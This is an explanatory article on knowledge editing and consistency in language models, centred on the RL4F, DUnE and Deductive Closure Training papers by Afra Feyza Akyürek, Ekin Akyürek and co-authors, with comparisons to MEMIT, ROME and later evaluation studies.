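# The work of Ekin Akyürek, Afra Feyza Akyürek and co-authors on knowledge editing and consistency in language models

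## The papers, their authors and the problem of updating a language model

Model editing means changing a language model's output on a chosen subject without retraining the model from scratch. Between 2023 and 2025, Ekin Akyürek, then at MIT, co-wrote three papers on correcting and updating language models, two of them with Afra Feyza Akyürek, then at Boston University. The later two papers build on the idea that a model can itself infer what follows from a new text and then train on those consequences.

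Language models need editing because of how they store facts. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The facts it learns are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and there is no single entry to look up and overwrite. If the text contained an error, or a fact has changed since, the model keeps giving the wrong or outdated answer. Retraining it on newer text would help, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that the cost can be prohibitive for a large model. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for editing in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*.

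### What an edit should change

Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, illustrate the difficulty with a change of British prime minister. A model whose training text dates from Boris Johnson's time in office will name him as prime minister. Suppose somebody gives it an edit, the new information that Rishi Sunak is prime minister. Once the model names Sunak, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, although the edit doesn't mention a wife. This spread of an edit to the answers that follow from it is called propagation.

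Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, had already used the example in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing methods. They found real changes of fact by comparing two copies of the public database Wikidata, one from April 2021 and one from April 2023, which is why Liz Truss's seven weeks in office do not appear. (Sunak himself left office in July 2024, so a model with this edit would by now need another.)

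Zhong and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit, written (s, r, o → o*), keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. A multi-hop question relies on a chain of triples in which the object of each is the subject of the next. "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has two hops. It mentions the first subject, the United Kingdom, and asks for the last object. Before the edit, the chain runs through Boris Johnson to Carrie Johnson. After the edit, it runs through Rishi Sunak, but the edit doesn't include the fact needed for the second hop, so the model can't work out the right name unless it already knows whom Sunak married.

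Researchers therefore test the links separately as well as together. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses three measures. In the British case, they would test whether the model names Sunak in answer to a rephrased question about the prime minister, whether it can still name Sunak's wife, and whether it can answer the two-hop question that joins these facts.

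An edit can also change unrelated answers. After an edit that makes Sunak the British prime minister, a model should still give Boris Johnson as Carrie Johnson's husband and someone else as Canada's prime minister. A model that named Sunak as the leader of every country would fail this requirement, which is called locality. Meng and colleagues test locality with neighbouring subjects. After editing a model to answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball, they ask it what sport Kobe Bryant plays.

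The boundary between propagation and locality is hard to define. Salehoof and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs to which the new fact applies, meaning the original question and its paraphrases. The edited model should return the new answer for these inputs and behave exactly as before for all others. Read literally, this definition excludes propagation. The correct answer to the question about the wife is not "Rishi Sunak", so the question falls outside the scope, and a model that correctly changed its answer to Akshata Murty would count as violating locality.

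*DUnE* (Afra Feyza Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defines more usefully which answers an edit should affect. In its example, an edit stating that 13 plus 62 is 75 should also determine the answer to a word problem about two baskets holding 13 and 62 apples, but should not affect an estimate of how many apples there are in 100 pounds. Work on propagation needs a looser definition like this, even though it requires judging in each case which answers depend on the edit.

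### Prompt or weights

One of the two places to put a correction is the prompt, the text the model receives as input. In the simplest version, the sentence "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is Rishi Sunak" goes above the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the correction holds only while the sentence is in the prompt.

Retrieval automates this by searching a store of texts outside the model and placing the text most relevant to the question in the prompt. For multi-hop questions, Zhong and colleagues built a more elaborate version called MeLLo, which has the model break the question into parts. The model first generates the question of who the British prime minister is and drafts the answer "Boris Johnson". The system then fetches the closest stored edit, which names Sunak. The model detects the contradiction and uses Sunak's name in the next part, which asks whom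 he married.

A correction in the prompt can also be a critique, a plain-language comment on what is wrong with an answer the model has already given. Here the critique might be "Boris Johnson is no longer prime minister", and the model would then answer again.

Such methods work on models whose owners withhold the weights, and a user can withdraw a correction by deleting it. Afra Feyza Akyürek, Pan and colleagues count this reversibility as a main advantage. They also expect retrieval to become harder as the store grows and its contents start to conflict.

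The other place to put new information is the weights. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small set of texts, here perhaps only the sentence about Sunak. Afterwards the model needs no reminder in its prompt. Fine-tuning makes the training sentences more probable, but the DCT paper stresses that it does not necessarily do the same for their logical consequences. Fine-tuning on a handful of sentences also tends to make a model repeat them too readily and forget other things.

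MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, directly calculates changes to selected weights and can do this for thousands of facts at once. It relies on earlier experiments that traced where a model recalls a fact. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, much of this recall happens in one type of component in layers 3 to 8, when the model processes the last word of the subject (here, "United Kingdom").

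MEMIT first searches for an internal state that would make the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak". It then alters the weights of those layers so that they produce this state on their own. To do so, it treats a weight matrix W₀ as a kind of lookup table, which turns a key (a list of numbers standing for the subject) into a value (a list of numbers standing for what the model associates with that subject). The change to the matrix is

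Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the subjects to edit. R is the difference between the values the edits require and those the old matrix returns for these keys. C₀ summarises the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of inputs because they cannot observe what the original training stored. The formula is a least-squares solution that brings the new associations as close to their targets as possible while disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Weighting C₀ more heavily makes the change smaller, which improves locality but weakens the edits somewhat. MEMIT spreads the change over the six layers, starting from the lowest and recalculating after each.

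MEMIT does well on the usual tests. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J at once. The model then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. With ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, which inserts one fact at a time, accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

However, the calculation targets only one completion of one sentence, with some random text in front to make the result more robust. It doesn't take the prime minister's wife into account. Zhong and colleagues measured how this affects propagation. They used up to four invented edits per question, on chains of two to four facts, and kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. They counted a question as answered if the model got any of three phrasings right.

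| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every single fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | The same, with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The MEMIT row is the most striking. When asked for one fact at a time, the edited model could produce every fact it needed in nine cases out of ten, but it answered only 7% of the questions that required combining those facts. The comparison with 40.5% needs some caution. Before editing, GPT-J was already poor at multi-hop questions, even when it knew all the facts. It may also have answered some of them from memory, since plenty of ordinary text mentions the prime minister's wife by name, and no such text exists for an invented edit. Neither point excuses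 the editing methods, because a user who updates a model wants the new answers, whatever the reason they are missing.

### Who wrote what

The earliest of the papers, *RL4F*, deals with corrections in the prompt. Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained a small model to write critiques that help the much larger GPT-3 revise its answers. The paper came out as a preprint in May 2023 and then at ACL 2023, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Afra Feyza Akyürek did a significant part of the work as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI. The conference record also lists Ashwin Kalyan, Peter Clark, Derry Wijaya and Niket Tandon as authors, and the preprint adds Aman Madaan.

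*DUnE* followed in December 2023 at EMNLP, another large conference in the field, in Singapore. It is a benchmark whose edits are ordinary sentences and need not be triples. Its authors are Afra Feyza Akyürek, Eric Pan, Garry Kuwanto and Derry Wijaya. Ekin Akyürek is easily mistaken for an author because "Akyürek et al., 2023" is the normal short citation for both DUnE and RL4F, but he is not one. The paper's acknowledgements thank him, Jacob Andreas and several others for discussions and comments on drafts, and his page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of publications, lists RL4F and DCT but not DUnE.

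Deductive Closure Training (DCT) appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and that August in the Findings of ACL 2024, a companion volume to the main conference proceedings. The method fine-tunes a model on statements it has derived from a starting text and judged to be true. In the British example, the training text could include a sentence about Akshata Murty. Afra Feyza and Ekin Akyürek wrote the paper with Leshem Choshen, Derry Wijaya and Jacob Andreas.

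Zweiger, Pari and colleagues released the most recent of the four papers, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), as a preprint in June 2025. They adopt DCT's practice of fine-tuning on implications and add a training stage in which the model learns to write more useful ones. The six authors, all from MIT, include Ekin Akyürek, listed fourth, but not Afra Feyza Akyürek.

Afra Feyza Akyürek is the first author of RL4F, DUnE and DCT, a place that in this field usually goes to the person who did most of the work. Editing was closer to the centre of her research than of Ekin Akyürek's. She describes her main interest as feedback in natural language and how it can bring a model's outputs into line with facts, requirements or preferences. DUnE defines an edit in nearly the same way. She completed her doctorate at Boston University in May 2025 under Derry Wijaya. As of January 2026, she listed her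 job as research scientist at Scale AI, working on the later stages of model training and on evaluation.

Ekin Akyürek earned his doctorate at MIT under Jacob Andreas. His thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (2025), is about how models learn a task from examples in the prompt and about brief additional training on the input at the time of use. As of April 2026, he listed his job as research scientist at OpenAI, working on reinforcement learning for general-purpose agents. The dblp bibliography lists three further papers he wrote with Afra Feyza Akyürek, on compositional generalisation (2021), learning new categories from few examples (2022) and matching a model to individual people's preferences (2025).

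## Correcting a model through its prompt: RL4F and DUnE

RL4F trains a model to generate corrections in ordinary language, while DUnE supplies such corrections and tests whether a model uses them. In their main experiments, neither paper changes the weights of the model that receives the correction. The models they tested, which included GPT-3, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, have since been replaced by far stronger ones. The scores below are therefore out of date, though comparisons between methods on the same model are less so than the absolute numbers.

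### RL4F: training a critic

By 2023 several groups had found that a large model could often repair an answer once a person told it what was wrong. But human critiques are expensive, and the owners of the best models didn't release the weights. Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues therefore left GPT-3 as it was. As the critic they chose T5-large, an open model with 770 million weights, less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. The loop runs as follows:

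1. GPT-3 receives a task, along with a few worked examples, and answers it.
2. T5 receives the task and the answer, and generates a critique.
3. GPT-3 receives the task, its first answer and the critique, and generates a revised answer.
4. A program scores the revised answer against a reference answer. The score is the reward for training T5.

T5 first learns from example critiques. Reinforcement learning then makes the critiques that earned high rewards more probable, with a penalty if T5 changes too much from the starting model. The reward depends only on what GPT-3 outputs when given a critique, so the second stage can use ordinary pairs of tasks and correct answers, which are easier to find than critiques.

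The simplest task was to sort between 3 and 12 words alphabetically. If the words are "mug, greek, book, house" and GPT-3 answers "book, greek, house", a good critique is "The word mug is missing." The reward is

R = 1 − d(ŷ, y) / max(|ŷ|, |y|)

Here ŷ is the revised list, y is the correct list, and d is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The bars stand for the number of words in a list. If GPT-3 left "mug" out again despite the critique, the reward would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

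| Critique given to GPT-3 | Lists sorted perfectly |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 63.7% |
| From T5 trained only on example critiques | 38.9% |
| The fixed sentence "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| From T5 after RL4F | 66.1% |
| Correct critiques | 75.9% |

The critic trained only on examples made GPT-3's results worse. Its examples came from a program that dropped, repeated, replaced, added or moved words, and GPT-3's mistakes didn't follow the same pattern. In one case the critic wrongly flagged "melted" as out of place, and GPT-3 moved it from its correct position. Reinforcement learning recovered those losses and raised the score by 27 points.

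RL4F's gain over the fixed sentence, however, is 0.2 points, or two lists in a test set of 1,000. The fixed sentence is three words long and gives nearly all of the benefit. RL4F's advantage is slightly larger when GPT-3 revises repeatedly. Further rounds fixed up to seven more lists, while repeating the fixed sentence fixed none and sometimes scrambled lists that were already right.

RL4F did better at planning everyday tasks, where it had only 253 training examples. It scored 22.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a 0–100 scale. The fixed sentence scored 15.8 and critiques written by people scored 40.7, so RL4F closed about a quarter of the gap between the two.

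Some of the remaining errors came from GPT-3's revisions. One plan for taking a bus went straight from locking the front door to riding the bus. The critic correctly pointed out that one has to be at the bus stop first, but GPT-3 added "walk to the bus stop" after "ride the bus".

Each task needed its own critic and a supply of reference answers. A critic's knowledge is also limited to its training, so it could generate "Boris Johnson is no longer prime minister" only if that training had covered the change. RL4F is therefore better suited to errors visible in the answer itself than to updates, which need an outside source.

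### DUnE: any sentence can be an edit

DUnE provides that outside source. Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues define an edit as any natural-language expression meant to make a model's outputs conform to a fact, a requirement, a natural phenomenon or a preference. Even an explanation of why a stereotype is harmful fits this definition. Each edit comes with edit queries, questions whose answers should reflect it. The benchmark also contains locality queries, which resemble the edit queries but have answers that no edit should change.

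There are 951 edits, 6,092 edit queries and 4,037 locality queries, so 10,129 queries in all. They cover four domains:

- New information has 200 events from 2022, taken from Wikipedia, such as the first successful transplant of a pig's heart into a person. GPT-4 generated five multiple-choice questions on each.
- For scientific reasoning, GPT-4 turned school exam questions into 223 statements of the principles behind them, then generated new questions that rely on the same principles.
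- Arithmetic has 184 equations with random numbers, which GPT-4 turned into word problems.
- Debiasing has 344 explanations by GPT-3.5 of why a stereotyped answer is wrong, with questions that invite such an answer.

One arithmetic edit is "54 * 76 = 4104". In its query, a shop owner called Jasmine buys 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen, and the model has to give the total. The problem contains no multiplication sign and doesn't mention 4104, so a retrieval system has to match it to the equation through the numbers 54 and 76. The model then has to identify 4104 as the answer.

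Two people checked samples of the data. They agreed on 94% of a first batch of 100 items and settled the rest by discussion. They then checked 100 items from each of five subsets, two of them for debiasing, and found 94% to 100% of the items in each valid. In one debiasing subset, 13 of 100 items had initially failed, so they reviewed that whole subset. In total, people reviewed about a tenth of the dataset.

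For arithmetic, GPT-4 also answered each word problem independently, and the final set contains only problems where its answer matched the equation. This filter removes badly written problems, but also problems that GPT-4 tends to get wrong, which partly explains its 90% score before any edit.

### What the models did with the edits

The paper compares five ways of applying an edit. Fine-tuning trains the model on all the edits, unmodified. BM25, a keyword search method, ranks the stored edits by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for length. Embedding retrieval converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and picks the edit closest to the query. Both retrieval methods always put an edit in the prompt, even when none is relevant.

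SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a filter, a small classifier that scores every stored edit against the query. If the highest-scoring edit scores above 0.5, it goes to a separate model trained to answer in line with edits. Otherwise the original model answers as usual. Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues trained the classifier on a separate set of DUnE examples, but replaced the separate model with the original one, prompted to follow the edit.

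For the fifth method, the experimenters put the correct edit in the prompt themselves. This gives an approximate ceiling for the retrieval methods.

| Accuracy (%) | New information, Llama 2 | New information, GPT-4 | Arithmetic, Llama 2 | Arithmetic, GPT-4 | Science, Llama 2 | Science, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 39.9 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.6 | – | 43.0 | – | 54.4 | – |
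| Embedding retrieval | 49.9 | 33.3 | 32.7 | 89.8 | 50.6 | 88.3 |
| SERAC | 40.2 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 90.0 | 55.0 | 88.1 |
| BM25 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 42.9 | 90.0 | 61.5 | 89.9 |
| Correct edit in prompt | 90.2 | 98.1 | 82.3 | 96.2 | 62.4 | 90.6 |

BM25 nearly solves the new-information questions, but they suit a method that matches words, because GPT-4 generated each question from the text of the edit and the same names and dates appear in both. SERAC hardly changes the score on these questions, possibly because its classifier was trained on events of 2021.

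In arithmetic the order is reversed. An equation contains few keywords for BM25 to match, and BM25 doesn't improve Llama 2, while SERAC adds 17 points. The difference is larger for Flan-T5-XXL, the largest of Google's open Flan-T5 models, with 11 billion weights. Its score rises from 8.6% to 13.5% with BM25, 43.9% with SERAC and 95.5% with the correct equation in the prompt.

The paper identifies two gaps from results like these. The first is between the score with retrieved edits and the score with the correct edit in the prompt. This gap is huge for Flan-T5-XXL in arithmetic, and better retrieval could close it. The second is between the score with the correct edit and a perfect score, which better retrieval can't close. Llama 2 on science is the clearest case. BM25 comes within a point of the score with the correct edit, but that score is only 62.4%, so the model gets more than a third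 of the questions wrong even with the relevant principle in its prompt.

The debiasing results are worse. The score here is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so lower is better. In one subset, putting the correct edit in the prompt cut Bard's score from 50.5% to 19.4%. But it raised the score of Flan-T5-Base, a small model, from 39.4% to 74.4%, and that of the larger Flan-T5-XXL from 61.1% to 78.6%. The wording of the edits may be part of the cause. An edit explaining why it is wrong to assume that "the woman" is weaker contains the words of the stereotyped answer, and a model that follows instructions poorly may copy them.

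BM25, the best method on two domains, also generally lowered accuracy on the locality queries. Almost every method hurt performance on the debiasing locality queries, which mention race, gender or religion but have a clear answer in the text. Llama 2 refused to answer most of these and nearly all the debiasing edit queries, so its near-zero bias score is not evidence that it applied the edits.

### Does retrieval beat specialised editing?

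The paper concludes that retrieval can outperform specialised editing techniques, but its experiments support this only narrowly. The only specialised editor tested was SERAC, which is itself a form of retrieval and ran without its second trained model. The comparison included no method that edits weights directly, such as ROME or MEMIT, partly because these need triples. The fine-tuned models were trained on only the edits, without the questions or consequences that later training methods add.

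Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, filled part of this hole when they reused three of DUnE's domains, leaving out debiasing. Their own method, EditCoT, has the model write out its reasoning, searches the store for edits that contradict a step, and passes any conflict to a trained helper that rewrites the reasoning. The original model then answers from the new version. Like RL4F, it puts a trained assistant beside a model whose weights stay fixed. These are their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights:

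| Accuracy (%) | New information | Arithmetic | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30.3 | 74.1 | 11.1 |
| ROME | 69.1 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| BM25 retrieval | 89.2 | 84.0 | 81.6 |
| EditCoT | 91.3 | 90.7 | 85.0 |

Retrieval beats ROME clearly on new information but only barely on science. With Qwen2.5-14B, the other model tested, ROME did better on science, 75.5% to 70.7%. ROME was at a disadvantage because GPT-4o first had to condense the longer edits into triples. The comparison also has no scores for the unedited models on these queries, so it is unclear how much difference, if any, ROME made.

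Wang and colleagues also measured the harm from always inserting an edit. On DUnE's locality queries for new information, Llama 3 scored 65.2% before editing and 34.3% with plain retrieval. EditCoT, which checks for a conflict first, scored 59.7%.

Salehoof and colleagues describe a similar pattern for edits that change the definition of a concept. On the RelEdit benchmark, placing stored edits in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. DUnE's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for short edits that a search can find, provided something filters out the irrelevant ones.

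### Longer texts and better fine-tuning

Most of the later work on free-text edits uses longer passages and other benchmarks. In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain why ROME and MEMIT struggle with such passages. Both make their change at the last word of the subject, and a paragraph may have no single subject. Even on short questions, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% when it made the change at the last word of the question instead. Their alternative, UnKE, trains a whole layer of the model and works from the end of the question. They also built UnKEBench, a benchmark with long-text answers.

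Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, then showed that much of fine-tuning's bad reputation on this task came from poor settings. They varied whether training counted every word of the target text or only the last, which parts of the model it changed, and whether the input followed the model's usual chat format. They then measured how closely Llama 3's answers to paraphrased UnKEBench questions matched the target text. Their best version of fine-tuning scored 97.1 out of 100, against 77.6 for AnyEdit, the strongest specialised method, and 28.5 for MEMIT. However, fine-tuning preserved the model's original answers to unrelated questions less well than AnyEdit did (50.0 against 60.2). The weak fine-tuning results in DUnE are therefore weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do with good settings.

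*ManiEdit*, a weight-editing method from September 2026, outperformed SERAC and two other memory-based editors on successive free-text edits. The paper reports an average lead of about six points over the best of the three on detailed questions about the edited texts. The comparison doesn't include the simpler option of putting the whole passage in the prompt.

DUnE has no queries that combine several edits, and none that test whether a model returns to its old answer after someone withdraws an edit. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) fills the first gap by rewriting the triples in MQuAKE as short passages and keeping the original multi-hop questions. The editing step never uses those questions, so a model can't memorise the answers.

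### How reliable are the scores?

Research on evaluation has cast doubt on many of the high scores for weight editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual tests supply the correct preceding words at each step of the answer and stop the model at the right length, which no user could do. An edited model therefore passes even if it would have gone on repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". When models had to generate and finish their own answers, the average success rate of six editing methods on a set of ordinary questions fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. DUnE avoids the worst of these problems because it asks models for their own letter or short answer.

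Making edits one after another is even harder. After 1,000 edits, average success in the realistic test was about 9%, and MEMIT's was close to zero. Simple fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%. Yang and colleagues left out methods that work through the prompt, so their results don't show how well retrieval would have done.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, did include such methods, although they tested only two small, old models. They found that the best method can depend on the scoring rule. With GPT-J on one common benchmark, MEMIT scored 86.6% and edits in the prompt scored 79.4% when the test only checked whether the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one. When the model had to generate the answer, edits in the prompt scored 51.1% and MEMIT scored 46.2%. Prompt methods did best with few edits on the harder benchmarks,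 but MEMIT's performance declined less as the number of edits grew.

Locality scores have problems of their own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, took 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset, and put them to an unedited Llama 3. Its answers agreed with the reference answers only about 33% of the time. A test that counts every mismatch as damage would blame an edit for errors that were there before it. They propose comparing the model with its former self, for example through

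L(q) = D_KL( f_θ(q) ‖ f_θ*(q) )

where f_θ(q) is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next words after question q, and f_θ* is the same after editing. The measure D_KL is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets diverge. DUnE uses reference answers too, but it reports each model's accuracy before editing alongside, which removes part of the problem.

Newer editors do keep working over long series of edits. *ALOE* (2026) describes one with which the model still gave the new answer at least 95% of the time after up to 1,301 edits, with almost no effect on unrelated answers, while ROME and MEMIT collapsed. But it succeeded on only 22% to 47% of rephrased questions.

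Weight edits can also make a model worse at using corrections in its prompt. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tests this in a deliberately difficult set-up where each question brings up one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. The model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly before editing, 45.4% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, and 2.9% after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a later method of the same family. Anyone combining the two kinds of correction therefore has to test them together.

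## How Deductive Closure Training makes a model more consistent

Deductive Closure Training (DCT) fine-tunes a model on corrections drawn from its own output, whereas in RL4F and DUnE the corrections come from outside the model being corrected.

Deductive Closure Training can work because language models are often better at judging how two statements relate than at judging either one alone. Afra Feyza Akyürek, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that can't answer how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but may answer correctly when its prompt includes the sentence "Charlie Chaplin lived between 1889 and 1977". It may also identify a contradiction between this sentence and the claim that he lived in the 21st century. Ordinary fine-tuning makes little use of this ability. In IBM Research's *Teaching AI models to improve themselves*, co-author Leshem Choshen says, "Models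 were never factual machines." Language models generate probable text, and rewording a question often changes the answer.

Deductive Closure Training is meant to make a model coherent and complete. The paper calls a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are logically compatible. A model that gives high probability both to "Boris Johnson was born in New York" and to "Boris Johnson was born in Boston" is therefore not coherent. A model is complete if, whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it also gives high probability to Q. For example, a model is not complete if it gives high probability to Johnson being born in New York but not to his being born in the United States. A model with both properties is closed under deduction. The deductive closure of a set of statements is that set plus everything that follows from it.

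A model must be closed in this sense to be truthful, but closure isn't enough, because a set of false statements can be consistent. The paper warns that DCT could also train a model on such a set.

### The algorithm

1. **Seeds.** DCT starts from seed documents, which in the experiments are single claims or questions.
2. **Related statements.** One prompt has the model list implications of the seed. Another asks for claims that look very similar but contradict it.
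3. **Double-check (optional).** The model receives the seed with each generated statement and decides, after a short written discussion, whether the first really implies or contradicts the second. DCT discards the statements that fail.
4. **Truth probabilities.** The model sees a few claims with the labels "true" and "false", followed by the new statement. The relative probability of "true" as the next word is its estimate for that statement.
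5. **Consistency check.** DCT chooses the most probable set of labels that contains no conflict with the seed.
6. **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on the statements with the label "true".

The fifth step uses the formula

T* = argmax_T c(T) · ∏ⱼ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

Here the rⱼ are the statements, including the seed, tⱼ is the label of rⱼ, and T is a full set of labels. The product is the probability of T if we treat the statements as independent. The factor c(T) is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 otherwise. If the seed is true, consistency requires every implication to be true and every contradiction to be false. If the seed is false, any labels for the other statements are consistent.

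DCT can still use statements it labels false as training examples for fact-checking. For instance, if it labels "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" false, it can train the model to answer "False" when asked to verify that claim.

DCT includes the seeds in the check when the model writes them itself, because any of them may be wrong. When the seeds come from a trusted source, or from a user who wants to insert a new fact, DCT fixes their label as true and only has to discard whatever conflicts with them.

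### A worked example

Suppose the model has written the seed "Boris Johnson was born in Boston" and generated the implication "Boris Johnson was born in the United States" and the contradiction "Boris Johnson was born in New York". It gives the seed a 0.55 probability of being true, the implication 0.9 and the contradiction 0.8 (these probabilities are invented).

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Consistent? | Probability |
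|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | No | 0.396 |
| True | True | False | Yes | 0.099 |
| True | False | True | No | 0.044 |
| True | False | False | No | 0.011 |
| False | True | True | Yes | 0.324 |
| False | True | False | Yes | 0.081 |
| False | False | True | Yes | 0.036 |
| False | False | False | Yes | 0.009 |

Each of the three statements looks true on its own, and the first row has the highest probability, but that row puts Johnson's birth in two cities, so its c(T) is 0. Five of the eight combinations are consistent. The only consistent one that keeps the seed scores 0.099, while the best one that rejects it scores 0.324. DCT therefore rejects Boston and trains on New York and the United States, which happens to be correct.

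The formula treats seeds asymmetrically. Let s be the seed's probability, p that of an implication and c that of a contradiction. DCT keeps the seed only if

s / (1 − s) > ∏ max(p, 1 − p) / p × ∏ max(c, 1 − c) / (1 − c)

where the first product runs over the implications and the second over the contradictions. No factor on the right can be less than 1, so a seed with a probability below 0.5 always fails. In the example the right-hand side is 4, and the seed would have needed a probability above 0.8. The check can thus demote a seed that the model believes, but it can't rescue one that the model already doubts, however certain the model is of everything the seed implies. This follows from the logic, since a false seed constrains nothing. It also means that DCT ignores some evidence a person would use, because a claim whose consequences all turn out to be true is usually more credible for it.

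Deductive Closure Training can label an implication true even when the model assigns it a probability below 0.5. If the model assigns a seed statement a probability of 0.9 and its implication 0.4, labelling both true scores 0.36, while labelling both false scores 0.06.

The check also compares each generated statement only with the seed, not with the other generated statements. After rejecting "born in Boston", DCT could label both "born in New York" and "born in Chicago" as true if the model rated each above 0.5.

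### Why a model might learn from its own text

When the model writes the seeds as well, the whole procedure adds no outside information. The paper's Proposition 1 gives two conditions under which accuracy should rise anyway. It analyses a simpler procedure in which the model generates a seed question q₀ with an answer a₀, and from these one further question q with its answer. The model then trains on an unlimited supply of such examples until it has fully learned them. Write a₀* for the correct answer to q₀ and a* for the correct answer to q. The conditions are:

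1. p(a₀* | q, q₀) ≥ p*. Whichever seed question led to q, the model had answered it correctly with a probability of at least p*.
2. E[p_LM(a* | q, q₀, a₀*)] ≥ p_LM(a* | q) / p*. On average over the seed questions, having a correct seed pair in the prompt multiplies the probability of a correct answer to q by at least 1/p*.

After training, the probability of answering q correctly is an average over the seed pairs that could have led to q. The proof counts cases with a wrong seed answer as zero, which can only lower the average. By condition 1, the resulting value is at least p* times the average in condition 2, and that product is at least the original probability.

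Suppose p* is 0.8 and the model currently answers q correctly half the time. Condition 2 then requires the model's average probability of answering q correctly to be at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when the prompt includes a correct seed pair. If that average is 0.75, the probability of a correct answer after training is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The guarantee covers only a simplified procedure with no consistency check, so it doesn't show what the check contributes. It also applies only where the model's current probability is at most p*, because condition 2 would otherwise require an average above 1. With p* at 0.8, this excludes a question that the model already answers correctly 90% of the time. The printed proposition also has a slip in its wording, since it gives the new probability as "greater than" the old one, while the proof establishes only "at least". With an average of exactly 0.625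 in the example, the guaranteed probability would be 0.5, the same as the old one.

Condition 1 is the more doubtful one in practice. The paper defends it by arguing that a model tends to generate questions that were common in its training text and is more likely to answer those correctly. It also cites a counterexample in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which models repeat common human misconceptions.

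Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, later gave a more general account of this kind of self-improvement. They use "coherence" differently, to mean the joint probability of the model's answers, with each conditioned on those before it. They prove that favouring answers with a high joint probability optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when some correct labels are available. The guarantee is strongest when the original model closely approximates the process that generated the true answers. Their theory covers several related methods but doesn't treat DCT. Like condition 1, it depends on the model already being mostly right.

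### Fact-checking results

Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues ran all their tests on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. For fact-checking, they used CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. The model had to label 1,371 claims. In the main experiment, the model wrote its own seeds from a prompt that asked for ten factual claims at a time. The table gives averages over three runs.

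| Method | Statements generated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with four labelled examples | – | 71.7 ± 0.0 |
| DCT, seeds only | 93 | 80.0 ± 4.6 |
| DCT, with implications and contradictions | 586 | 83.5 ± 3.0 |
| The same, without the consistency check | 586 | 77.5 ± 2.8 |
| The same, with the check and double-checking | 313 | 83.7 ± 2.2 |

The full method gains 11.8 points over prompting, a large improvement for a model that received no new facts. But 8.3 of those points come from training on 93 seed claims that the model wrote and labelled itself, without their implications. The remaining 3.5 points fall within the error ranges, and the difference is not significant in the paper's own test. The full method also used about six times as much training text, and no run used 586 seed claims to test whether the amount of text alone would have had the same effect.

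The evidence for the consistency check is stronger. Without it, the same 586 statements gave 77.5%, less than the seeds alone. Generated statements therefore seem to help only after the bad ones are removed.

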